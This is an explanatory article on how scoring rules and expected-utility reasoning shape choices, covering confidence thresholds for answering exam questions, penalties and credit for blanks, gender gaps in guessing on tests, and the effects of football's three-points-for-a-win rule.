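# How scoring rules shape the choices of expected-utility agents

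## Scores, utility and choice under uncertainty

A scoring rule, set in advance, assigns a number to each combination of what an agent does and what then happens, with higher numbers being better. Examiners use such rules to mark papers, sports leagues to turn wins and draws into points, and weather services to grade forecasts. People who know the rule can adjust their behaviour to it. In the standard account from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, a rational agent does this by weighing every number in the rule, not only the highest. Two rules that give the same score for success can therefore lead the agent to different choices if they give different scores for failure or for not trying.

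An agent faces a question with one right answer. It can answer or abstain by leaving the question blank, so the outcome is right, blank or wrong. Each rule below gives 1 point for a right answer.

| Rule | Right | Blank | Wrong | Expected score of answering, 55% sure | Expected score of answering, 45% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Penalty | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
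| Credit for a blank | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The expected score of an option is the average of its possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigns to them. Under the penalty rule, an agent who is 55% sure expects 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.10 from answering and 0 from a blank. If she wants the highest expected score, she answers. She also answers under the no-penalty rule, but she abstains when a blank earns a guaranteed 0.6. An agent who is only 45% sure answers under the no-penalty rule and abstains under the other two.

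### Expected utility

Maximising the expected score makes sense for an agent who values points in proportion to their number. Expected utility theory does not assume that she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a decision in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do, a state is a feature of the world outside her control, and an outcome is what the act and the state produce together. In the example the acts are answering and abstaining, and the states are that her favoured answer is right and that it is wrong. A utility function U gives each outcome a number that measures how far she prefers it to the alternatives. The expected utility of an act A is then

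EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if she chooses A. An expected-utility agent picks the act with the largest sum.

A ranking of the outcomes is not enough to settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She would most like to be dry with her hands free, then dry with an umbrella, then wet. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, she should take the umbrella, because taking it guarantees 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, she should leave it, because taking it guarantees 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the middle outcome lies halfway between worst and best in the first and only a third of the way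 up in the second. Taking the umbrella has the same structure as leaving a question blank, because each secures the middle outcome whatever the state of the world.

### Which preferences have a utility function

The usual justification for attaching such numbers to preferences comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions on these preferences. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that whenever B ranks between A and C, some lottery over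 A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The continuity condition also gives a way to measure utility. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok as a holiday, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she finds the lottery exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can then be 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally well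 1, 4 and 5, which are the first set multiplied by 4 with 1 added. Preferences determine utility only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

Someone taking a test has no published odds on her own answers. For choices like this, the statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function, usually read as the agent's degrees of belief, and a utility function that is unique up to scale and shift. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990) write in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* that a person who is convinced her preferences could in principle be extended in Savage's way can estimate probabilities and utilities directly, then choose the act with the highest expected utility.

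Real preferences do not always meet the conditions. The best-known counterexample, from the French economist Maurice Allais in 1953, involves two separate choices and a draw from 100 tickets. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble in which 33 tickets win $2,500, 66 win $2,400 and one wins nothing. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between 34 tickets that win $2,400 and 33 that win $2,500, with nothing on the rest, and here many people go for the larger prize. Writing u for utility, the first preference implies

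0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.01 × u(0),

and the second implies the opposite inequality, so no utility function fits both. One line of defence holds that the outcomes need a fuller description, since winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret as well. Other theorists give up independence. Expected utility therefore remains disputed as a standard of rationality, and as a description of what people do it is known to fail in places.

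### Scale, shift and the middle score

An agent is risk-neutral if her utility rises in proportion to the score. For such an agent, scores can be rescaled and shifted, just as utilities can, without changing her choices. If an examiner replaces every score s by a × s + b, where a is positive, an option with expected score E now has expected score a × E + b, so the best option stays the best. For example, a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −1 for a wrong answer leads to the same choices as one that gives 10, 5 and 0, which is the first rule multiplied by 5 with 5 added. The second rule discourages doubtful answers exactly as much as the first, even though it has no negative scores.

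The constant must be added to every outcome to leave choices unchanged. Adding 0.6 only to the score for a blank turns the no-penalty rule into the rule with credit for a blank, and an agent who is 55% sure should then leave the question blank instead of answering it. A bonus for everyone who takes the test does not change choices within the test, but it could change who takes it, because people who stay home do not receive the bonus.

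With three outcomes, scale and shift use up two of the three numbers. As long as a right answer scores more than a wrong one, the examiner can rescale the rule so that wrong earns 0 and right earns 1. A blank then earns

m = (blank − wrong) / (right − wrong),

and the expected score of answering is simply p, the agent's probability of being right. She should answer when p is above m, which makes m her confidence threshold. It is 0 for the no-penalty rule, 0.5 for the penalty rule and 0.6 for the rule with credit for a blank. A confidence of 55% falls between the last two values and one of 45% falls below both, and that accounts for every choice in the example. A rule with four distinct outcomes has two such positions, and each further outcome adds another number that can matter.

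The same arithmetic applies outside tests. Schmeidler and Wakker describe a market vendor who can order 50 portions of ice cream at $1 each. All of them sell at $2 each in good weather, and none sell in bad weather. The vendor's profit is $50 or −$50 with an order and $0 without one, which is the penalty rule multiplied by 50. A risk-neutral vendor orders if good weather is more likely than not. Schmeidler and Wakker state the condition in utilities, with P as the probability of good weather: the vendor should order if P × U($50) + (1 − P) × U(−$50) is greater than U($0).

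### Attitudes to risk

A vendor who puts good weather at 55% might still decline to order, because losing $50 would hurt more than gaining $50 would help. The curvature of the utility function describes this attitude to risk. A concave function, which rises more and more slowly, makes an expected-utility agent risk-averse, meaning she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. A convex function, which rises faster and faster, makes her risk-seeking, so she prefers the gamble. A straight line makes her indifferent.

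The idea goes back to *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English translation of a Latin paper from 1738. Bernoulli supposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. In his example, a player who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on an even bet. She will end with 50 or 150, an average of 100, but with logarithmic utility the gamble is worth only as much to her as owning √(50 × 150), or about 86.6 ducats, so she does better to keep her money. A different utility function can lead to a different choice.

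| Utility of wealth w | Attitude to risk | Sure sum as good as an even chance of 50 or 150 | Position of a sure 100 between 50 and 150, in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Neutral | 100 | 0.50 |
| log w | Averse | 86.6 | 0.63 |
| w² | Seeking | 111.8 | 0.38 |

Suppose an examiner uses the penalty rule, pays the agent 50 ducats for each point gained and collects 50 for each point lost, and the agent starts with 100. The positions in the last column are then her confidence thresholds for answering. If she is 55% sure, she answers if her utility function is straight or convex but abstains if it is Bernoulli's logarithm, even though answering has the higher expected score.

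Bernoulli also considered a player who owns 200 ducats, for whom the same bet is equivalent to a loss of little more than 6. Her confidence threshold under the penalty rule is about 56%, so an agent who is 60% sure abstains if she has 100 ducats and answers if she has 200. The extra 100 ducats are hers whatever happens, so they raise every outcome by the same amount, yet they change her choice. Adding a constant to every utility never changes a choice, but adding one to every score or sum of money is guaranteed to leave choices unchanged only under risk neutrality. Smaller stakes also lower the threshold. At one ducat a point, the player with 100 ducats needs a confidence of just 50.25%. Bernoulli noted that the ordinary calculation with expected gains remains approximately valid for small stakes, and risk neutrality is a reasonable starting assumption for a single question worth little to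 the person answering it.

Many people are still cautious over small stakes, and the curvature of a utility function explains this badly. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an expected-utility agent is mildly risk averse over modest sums, it must be absurdly risk averse over large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of an agent who, at any level of wealth, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. That agent must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. An older objection is that curvature conflates different motives. One coffee drinker cannot tolerate more than a single cup, while another enjoys the second cup as much as the first but hates to risk having none. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, so expected utility theory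 has to give both the same concave function, even though only the first drinker gets less out of the second cup.

### Score, reward and utility

An agent's score, reward and utility can differ. The score is the number the rule assigns. The reward is whatever somebody attaches to the score, such as money, a grade or a place on a course. Utility measures the agent's own preferences among outcomes, including rewards, so an examiner cannot set it, although she can publish the rule and announce the reward.

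Bernoulli distinguished reward from utility using a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. He argued that a very poor man who comes by the ticket would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, while a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The price of a thing, he wrote, "is equal for everyone", but its utility depends on the person valuing it. He also noted an exception to his rule that a gain matters more to a poorer man: a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that gain more highly than a poorer man does. For such a prisoner, a sure gain of 1,000 might be worth very little and an even chance of 2,000 a great deal. He would then be risk-seeking over that range because of what the money can buy, not because he likes gambling.

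The reward can also be nonlinear in the score. A fixed payment per point makes the reward proportional to the score, but a certificate for everyone above a set mark does not. Expected utility theory allows preferences of any kind, including unselfish ones. A person who expects others to act on her answer may therefore leave a question blank to avoid misleading them, even if the rule doesn't penalize wrong answers.

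This limits what an examiner can learn from a blank. Under the penalty rule, with each point worth 50 ducats, a blank could come from a risk-neutral agent who is 45% sure or from an agent with 100 ducats and logarithmic utility who is 60% sure. To tell them apart, the examiner needs separate evidence about their beliefs or attitudes to risk.

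## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for a blank

An examiner who wants candidates to leave doubtful questions blank can take points off for wrong answers or give points for blanks. Either measure raises the confidence a candidate needs before it is worth answering, and the threshold from the previous section covers both. Write R, B and W for the scores of a right answer, a blank and a wrong answer, and p for the probability that her favoured answer is right. A risk-neutral candidate should answer when

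p > (B − W) / (R − W).

The numerator is how many more points a blank scores than a wrong answer, and the denominator is how many more a right answer scores than a wrong one. If a blank scores no more than a wrong answer, the threshold is zero or less and she loses nothing by answering every question, but if it scores as much as a right answer, she has nothing to gain from answering.

### From penalty to threshold

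Many exams give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a blank, and take off a penalty L for a wrong answer. With R = 1, B = 0 and W = −L, the confidence threshold becomes

t = L / (1 + L).

She should answer when the odds that she is right, p / (1 − p), are greater than L. If the penalty is 3 points, she should answer only when those odds are better than 3 to 1.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of answering, 60% sure | Expected score of answering, 80% sure |
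|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

An examiner who chooses the threshold t first can calculate the penalty L as L = t / (1 − t). High thresholds require very large penalties. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9, so one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, and a threshold of 99% requires a penalty of 99.

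Credit for a blank can produce the same thresholds without negative scores. The rule with a penalty of 3 gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −3 for a wrong answer. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0. In general, adding the penalty L and dividing by 1 + L gives a rule that awards 1 for a right answer, t = L/(1 + L) for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer, and a risk-neutral candidate's choices stay the same. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this equivalence to state scoring rules to language models. They prefer the version with credit because it is easier to explain: if a blank earns 75% of the marks, a candidate should answer when more than 75% sure.

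The equivalence extends to whole tests. If a candidate's total on n questions is S under the penalty rule, it is (S + n × L) / (1 + L) under the credit rule, so candidates rank in the same order. A prize for the top ten would go to the same people if they answered in the same way. However, the value of a fixed payment per point depends on the scale, and a pass mark has to be converted from one scale to the other. With a penalty of 3, a blank paper scores zero under the penalty rule and 75% of the maximum under the equivalent credit rule.

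### Chow's rule

The same threshold appears in pattern recognition, with penalties for errors and rejections in place of exam scores. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed a machine that sorts patterns, such as printed characters, into classes and can reject a pattern instead of classifying it. The machine chooses the most probable class, but rejects the pattern if that class's probability is below a fixed threshold. Chow showed that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of rejections.

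Suppose a candidate or a machine faces 100 questions and is 95% sure of 40 answers, 70% sure of 30 and 40% sure of the last 30. If these probabilities are accurate, the expected results are as follows.

| Threshold used | Right | Blank | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 0 | 29 | 71 | 42 | −16 |
| 0.50 | 59 | 30 | 11 | 59 | 48 | 26 |
| 0.75 | 38 | 60 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

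Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.50 removes 18 wrong answers and 12 right ones. Raising it again to 0.75 removes 9 more wrong answers and 21 more right ones. Each threshold gives the highest score under its own penalty, so choosing the right one requires knowing the penalty or guessing it.

The rule also requires accurate probabilities. If the candidate is right on only 40% of the answers she is 70% sure of, answering them under a penalty of 1 loses her 6 points on average, even though she applied the threshold correctly.

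### Correction for guessing

Most penalties in exams are much smaller than those in the tables, because their purpose is to cancel the gain from blind guessing. On a question with k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k. A penalty of 1/(k − 1) makes its expected score

1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × (1/(k − 1)) = 0.

For five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point. The threshold is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. Examiners call this correction for guessing. If a candidate knows the answers to some questions and guesses blindly on the rest, her expected total equals the number she knows. For example, if she knows 10 answers on a 20-question test, she can expect two right guesses and eight wrong ones on the other 10, and the eight quarter-point penalties cancel the two points she gains.

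A candidate who can rule out any option has a better chance than a blind guesser, and the penalty no longer cancels her gain.

| Options left, out of five | Chance of being right | Expected score of a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

If a candidate can rule out one option, the expected score from guessing is 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.0625. This is the reasoning behind the standard advice for the SAT, the American university admissions test. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, quotes that advice as saying that candidates should never guess at random but should guess if they can rule out at least one option. A risk-neutral candidate with any knowledge about a question should answer it.

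Risk aversion raises the threshold for answering. Suppose the candidate with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility has 100 ducats and each point is worth 80 ducats to her. A right answer leaves her with 180 ducats and a wrong one with 80, so her threshold is about 27.5% instead of 20%. If she has ruled out one option, she is 25% sure and leaves the question blank. Each such blank lowers her expected score by 0.0625 points compared with guessing, and 10 of them lower it by 0.625.

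Her caution is reasonable given her utility function, but it gives her a lower expected score than a bolder candidate who knows just as much. If each point were worth one ducat, her threshold would be only 20.1%, and she would answer.

### A laboratory test of willingness to guess

To find out whether people give up such points by skipping questions, an experimenter needs to know what they would have answered. Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, designed an experiment to address this problem and test whether women skip more questions than men. Her analysis covers 406 people who took part at a Harvard Business School laboratory between 2010 and 2012. They took a test of 20 four-option history questions from practice papers for the SAT subject tests. A right answer earned 1 point, a skipped question earned 0, and a wrong answer lost either nothing or a quarter of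 a point, depending on the group. Even a blind guess under the penalty had an expected score of 0.0625, so a risk-neutral subject would answer every question.

Baldiga then measured the possible reasons for skipping. Subjects accepted or declined 20 gambles on random numbers, with the same gains and losses as the test questions and chances of winning between 25% and 100%. They then saw the history questions again and had to answer every one. They also stated how sure they were of each answer, under a payment scheme that made honesty the most profitable choice whatever their attitude to risk.

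Without a penalty, all but one of the subjects answered every question. With the penalty, men skipped 1.57 questions on average and women skipped 2.84. Baldiga told some groups that the questions came from real SAT papers and converted their points to the SAT scale. Both sexes skipped fewer questions in these groups, but women still skipped more than men (2.04 versus 1.06).

Confidence did not explain the gap, since men and women who did equally well stated similar probabilities. Risk attitudes explained part of it. The riskiest gamble that men accepted had, on average, a 39% chance of winning, compared with 43% for women. When Baldiga compared people with the same stated confidence and the same riskiest gamble, women were still about a third more likely to skip a question. In the 2014 published article, also titled *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, she reports that risk preferences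 explain less than half of the gap.

These attitudes are hard to explain with a curved utility function. The risk-neutral threshold was 20% under the penalty, and a point was worth 50 cents. No plausible curvature over such small sums moves the threshold to 40%, for the reason Rabin gave. A person whose threshold is 40% behaves as though each point lost mattered about 2.7 times as much as a point gained.

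People were less cautious with questions than with gambles. About 65% of men and 80% of women declined the gamble with a 30% chance of winning, but both sexes skipped fewer than half of the questions they felt about 30% sure of. An examiner therefore could not predict what someone would leave blank from her choices between lotteries alone.

When Baldiga's subjects had to answer the questions they had skipped, they got 39.1% of them right. With a quarter-point penalty for wrong answers, answering would have gained them an average of 0.391 − 0.609 × 0.25 = 0.239 points per skipped question, nearly four times the expected gain from a blind guess. Even with a penalty of a third of a point, the full correction for guessing on four options, answering the same questions would have gained them 0.188 points each. Under the quarter-point penalty, women scored nearly half a point less on the 20-question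 test than men who knew as much. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Baldiga controlled for the number of skipped questions.

The setting was artificial in that there was no time limit and little money was at stake. A university place is worth far more, which might make candidates either more careful about their strategy or more afraid of a penalty.

### Evidence from real exams

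The clearest evidence from a high-stakes exam comes from Chile, which removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance test in 2015. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) compares results before and after the change. Under the old rule, women skipped many more questions than men, and the reform reduced the difference. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Other changes between cohorts could have contributed, since the comparison is between different years. But the penalty should affect the number of skipped questions most directly, and that number fell, as expected.

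The College Board made a similar change to the SAT in the United States. It announced in 2014 that it would drop the quarter-point penalty, and the redesigned test began in March 2016. The redesign also cut the number of options from five to four and changed the content, so it is poor evidence about the effect of penalties. For the older test, Baldiga cites Tannenbaum's analysis of mathematics papers from autumn 2001. He found that women skipped significantly more questions than men and estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the gap in their scores.

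Turkey's university entrance exam used the classic correction, with five options per question and a quarter of a point off for a wrong answer. In *Hit or miss?* (2022), Akyol, Key and Krishna had candidates' total scores but not their answers to individual questions, so they inferred skipping from the number of candidates at each score. On a 20-question test, candidates who answer everything can score 20, 18.75, 17.5 and so on, in steps of 1.25, while a single blank shifts the whole sequence down by 1. They estimated that women were more risk-averse than men, and stronger candidates more so than weaker ones, but these differences had little effect on scores.

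Another analysis of Turkish admissions data, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, compares candidates in different school tracks. Women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track, but there was no significant difference in the other tracks. Within the quantitative track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, while men skipped more in literature. A general dislike of risk would produce a gap in the same direction in every subject, so this pattern suggests that familiarity with a subject, or confidence in it, also matters. However, Baldiga found no difference in confidence on her history questions.

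Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020) examined Spain's 2019 national exam for medical residencies, which decides where doctors train and in what specialty. Well-prepared women skipped more questions than equally prepared men, but the gap was much smaller than the researchers had expected from earlier studies. The researchers concluded that the women who would answer more questions under a different rule were probably not the top scorers.

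Other work finds that the disadvantage is greatest for high-scoring women. Hartford and Spearman (2014) used a natural experiment with university students and found that a penalty hurt women in the upper part of the score distribution substantially more than other women. Women in Academia Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024) summarises a study from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, that also found the harm among the highest achievers. The study is probably the working paper by Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal, Iriberri and Rey-Biel that became a journal article in 2026. The citation list for *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls* includes the article as *Gender differences in willingness to guess revisited*. This pattern matters a good deal for selective courses, because a small shift in scores near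 the cut-off changes who gets a place.

If penalties and credit for blanks are equivalent, credit should also reveal differences in caution. Iriberri and Rey-Biel tested this on about 10,000 mathematics papers. A wrong answer always scored 0, while a blank scored 0 on half of each paper's questions and 1 point on the other half. Women left significantly more blanks than men when a blank earned the point, so the gender difference can appear even without negative marks. The wording also seems to matter little. Baldiga cites a field experiment by Krawczyk (2011) that presented a microeconomics question either as a chance to gain or as a chance to lose. The wording did not affect how often students answered, but women again skipped more than men.

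### Whether exams should have penalties

The usual argument for a penalty is that lucky guesses make scores less accurate. Consider a candidate who knows the answers to 10 of 20 questions and has no idea about the other 10, each of which has five options. Without a penalty she guesses, and her score averages 12 but typically differs from that by about 1.3 points (the standard deviation). With a penalty she may leave the 10 questions blank and score exactly 10. When candidates leave such questions blank, their ranking depends less on luck.

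The gain in accuracy comes entirely from the blanks. If the same candidate guesses despite the penalty, the standard deviation of her score rises to about 1.6 points, because right and wrong answers are now 1.25 points apart. If everyone answers every question, the penalty doesn't change the ranking, because a candidate with r right answers out of 20 scores r − (20 − r)/4 = 1.25 × r − 5, which rises with r. A penalty can make an exam more accurate only if it leads some people to skip questions, and cautious people skip more readily than bold ones.

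The critics' case rests on this difference. Baldiga argues that a test score should depend only on knowledge, but that under a penalty it also depends on willingness to guess. A simple remedy is to remove the penalty, which eliminated the gap in skipped questions in her experiment. Critics can also answer the point about luck, because luck matters less relative to the total score as a test gets longer, while caution matters just as much. Making a test four times as long only doubles the random variation from guessing, but it quadruples the points lost through caution.

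Defenders of penalties answer that the loss from caution is often small. Akyol, Key and Krishna concluded that a higher penalty would make the Turkish exam more precise with minimal effect on gender bias. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Funk and Perrone report a field experiment that also supports this view. They gave more than 500 microeconomics students at a large Spanish university a final exam and randomly varied which questions carried a penalty. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores.

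Both sets of findings can be right, because the points lost by skipping depend on which questions people skip. Under the standard correction, leaving a blank instead of guessing blindly doesn't change the expected score, but leaving a blank on a question that the candidate could have narrowed to two options lowers it by 0.375 points. Baldiga's subjects often skipped questions on which they had useful knowledge. Where candidates mostly skip questions on which they could only guess blindly, women can leave more blanks than men without losing much.

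Under the standard correction, nobody should skip a question on which she has any knowledge, so nearly every departure from the best strategy is towards caution. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold for answering to 50%. A candidate who is 40% sure of an answer is then right to skip the question, and would lose 0.2 points on average by answering it. Overconfidence and underconfidence both lower a candidate's expected score under this rule. That may suit an exam for doctors, say, where examiners care whether candidates know the limits of their knowledge. The rule would still penalise someone who needs to be 70% sure before she will answer.

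Dropping the penalty doesn't guarantee that everyone guesses. Baldiga cites research by Ben-Shakhar and Sinai on high school students in Jerusalem, in which girls skipped more questions than boys even when there was no penalty and the instructions told everyone to guess. Skipping gives up more expected points under that rule than it would with a penalty, because even a blind guess on a five-option question is worth 0.2 points on average. An examiner who removes the penalty should tell candidates plainly to answer everything, and check that they have.

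The evidence so far is stronger for removing a small correction for guessing than for keeping it, at least on long tests that rank people for scarce places. The correction improves accuracy only if candidates skip questions even when answering would not lower their expected score. The case for removing it is weaker for short tests, where luck has more influence, and for exams meant to test whether people know when to hold back.

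Some examiners have tried elimination testing, which lets students show partial knowledge by crossing out the options they believe to be wrong, instead of choosing one answer or leaving a blank. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compares this method with ordinary penalties. The share of students who left at least one question blank was lower under elimination testing by an average of 28.3% (range 14.8% to 50.0%), but average grades did not rise.

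## What a draw is worth

A draw falls between a win and a loss, much as a blank answer on an exam falls between a right answer and a wrong one. But a candidate can always leave a question blank, while a football team can only play in a way that makes a draw more or less likely, and its opponent can respond.

Suppose a team can switch from a cautious style to a bolder one. The bolder style turns some draws into wins, with probability w, and others into losses, with probability l. An extra win gains the difference between a win and a draw, and an extra loss costs the difference between a draw and a loss. For a team that wants the highest expected number of points, the bolder style pays when

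w × (win − draw) > l × (draw − loss).

Football leagues traditionally gave 2 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, but they now give 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that in 100 games the bolder style turns eight draws into wins (w = 0.08) and twelve into losses (l = 0.12).

| Rule | Gain from extra wins | Cost of extra losses | Net change per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1-0 | 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 | 0.12 × 1 = 0.12 | −0.04 |
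| 3-1-0 | 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 | 0.12 × 1 = 0.12 | +0.04 |

The condition is the confidence threshold for answering a question in another form. Divide the extra wins by all the changed results, and the bolder style pays when

w / (w + l) > (draw − loss) / (win − loss).

The right-hand side is a half under 2-1-0 and a third under 3-1-0. In the example, 40% of the changed results favor the team, which is enough under 3-1-0 but not under 2-1-0. Raising a win from 2 points to 3 has the same effect as keeping it at 2 and cutting a draw from 1 point to two thirds of a point.

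### When the opponent responds

England's Football League introduced three points for a win in the 1981–82 season. Lee and Parinduri (2013) write in *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?* that the league hoped to win back spectators after crowds had fallen by almost half from their 1950s peak. FIFA, the sport's world governing body, used the rule at the 1994 World Cup and extended it to leagues everywhere from 1995, expecting it to make teams attack more and score more goals.

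The calculation above supports that hope for a team that is level late in the game. But a team in the lead now loses 2 points instead of 1 if it concedes an equaliser, so it has more reason to bring on defenders, waste time or foul. Part of that increase is only a change of scale, because points have become easier to earn. Measured in wins, the leader's loss from an equaliser has risen from a half to two thirds, while the trailing team's gain has fallen from a half to a third. The rule therefore encourages attack while the score is level and defence once a team is ahead, so the total number of goals could rise or fall.

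The effect of a larger reward for winning also depends on the stage of the game. Brocas and Carrillo (2004), in *Do the “Three-Point Victory” and “Golden Goal” Rules Make Soccer More Exciting?*, used game theory to show that teams may have less incentive to attack when a win earns three points than when it earns two. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, summarise the reasoning. A larger reward for winning makes teams attack late in a level game, when the opponent has little time to reply. Weaker teams therefore defend more at the start, to avoid falling behind and to keep the chance of a late winner. In the model, the early caution outweighs the late attacking, so teams are more defensive on average.

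The 3-1-0 rule encourages bold play less in the first half than at the end of a level game, as an example shows. Suppose two equal teams that are level at half-time each go on to win 30% of the time and draw the other 40%, while a team that leads at half-time wins 70% of the time, draws 20% and loses 10%. Under 3-1-0, a team can then expect 2.3 points if it is ahead at half-time, 1.3 if it is level and 0.5 if it is behind. Compared with being level, being ahead is worth 1 point more and being behind 0.8 points less. Bold play in the first half therefore raises a team's expected points if more than 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of the level half-time scores it changes become leads for that team. The threshold at the end of a level game is 33%, and under 2-1-0 it is 50% at both stages.

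In this example the new rule still favours attack in the first half, though only a third as strongly as at the end. For two equal teams, early caution would become more attractive than it was under 2-1-0 only if games level at half-time ended with a winner more often than games in which one side led. Theorists disagree on the overall effect. Lee and Parinduri cite a 2008 model by Haugen in which three points for a win lead to more attacking play overall and a less balanced league.

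Differences in strength between the teams also matter. If a strong team attacks more, a weak one that does the same may concede far more often than it scores. Guedes and Machado (2002), in *Changing rewards in contests*, argued that when the gap is large enough, a bigger reward for winning makes the weaker team defend more. They found support for this in matches from Portugal's first division.

The new rule also changes the total number of points awarded in a game. Under 2-1-0 the two teams' points always total 2, so one team's gain is the other's loss. Under 3-1-0 they total 2 after a draw and 3 after a win. Two equal teams that meet twice in a season get 2 points each if they draw both games and 3 each if they win one apiece, so both could gain by agreeing to trade wins, at the expense of the rest of the league. The deal is hard to enforce, because the team that wins the first game has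 little reason to lose the second. But even without a deal, when two equal teams are tied during a game, each can expect 1.5 points if the game produces a winner and only 1 if it doesn't.

### Evidence from football

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, studied Spanish league football in the 1994–95 and 1998–99 seasons, before and after the rule change. They used difference-in-differences, comparing how each club's behaviour changed in the league with how it changed in a second competition where the incentives had stayed the same. This removes trends that affected the clubs' play everywhere, such as new tactics or fitter players.

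They found that teams put more effort into attacking but also much more into stopping opponents by foul means, which the researchers call sabotage. The number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored fewer goals and allowed fewer attempts on goal. Clubs that committed more sabotage drew smaller crowds at away games, and the rule reduced attendance. Palacios-Huerta (2019), in *Tras la senda de Galileo*, a survey of what economists have learned from sport, notes that sabotage is hard to study in most workplaces because people hide it. Researchers can observe it directly on a football pitch.

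Del Corral and colleagues objected to the choice of seasons. In 1998–99 FIFA also made tackling from behind a sending-off offence, so a comparison with that season could mix the effects of two rules. The objection is weaker if the tackling rule applied in both competitions, because comparing them would then remove much of its effect. To avoid the problem, they compared 1994–95 with the next season and counted red cards, which send a player off for serious or repeated fouls. They also recorded whether the player's team was losing, level or winning when the card was shown.

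| Position of the player's team | Red cards per match, 1994–95 (2-1-0) | Red cards per match, 1995–96 (3-1-0) |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Red cards nearly doubled for teams that were winning and fell for teams that were losing. We would expect this pattern if an equaliser now matters more to the leader and less to the team behind. Both changes remained after the researchers controlled for the minute, the teams, the referee, local rivalries and the size of the crowd. They found no significant change in the chance of a red card when they used the same controls but did not separate winning teams from losing ones. The study did not include a second competition for comparison, so another difference between the two seasons could have contributed.

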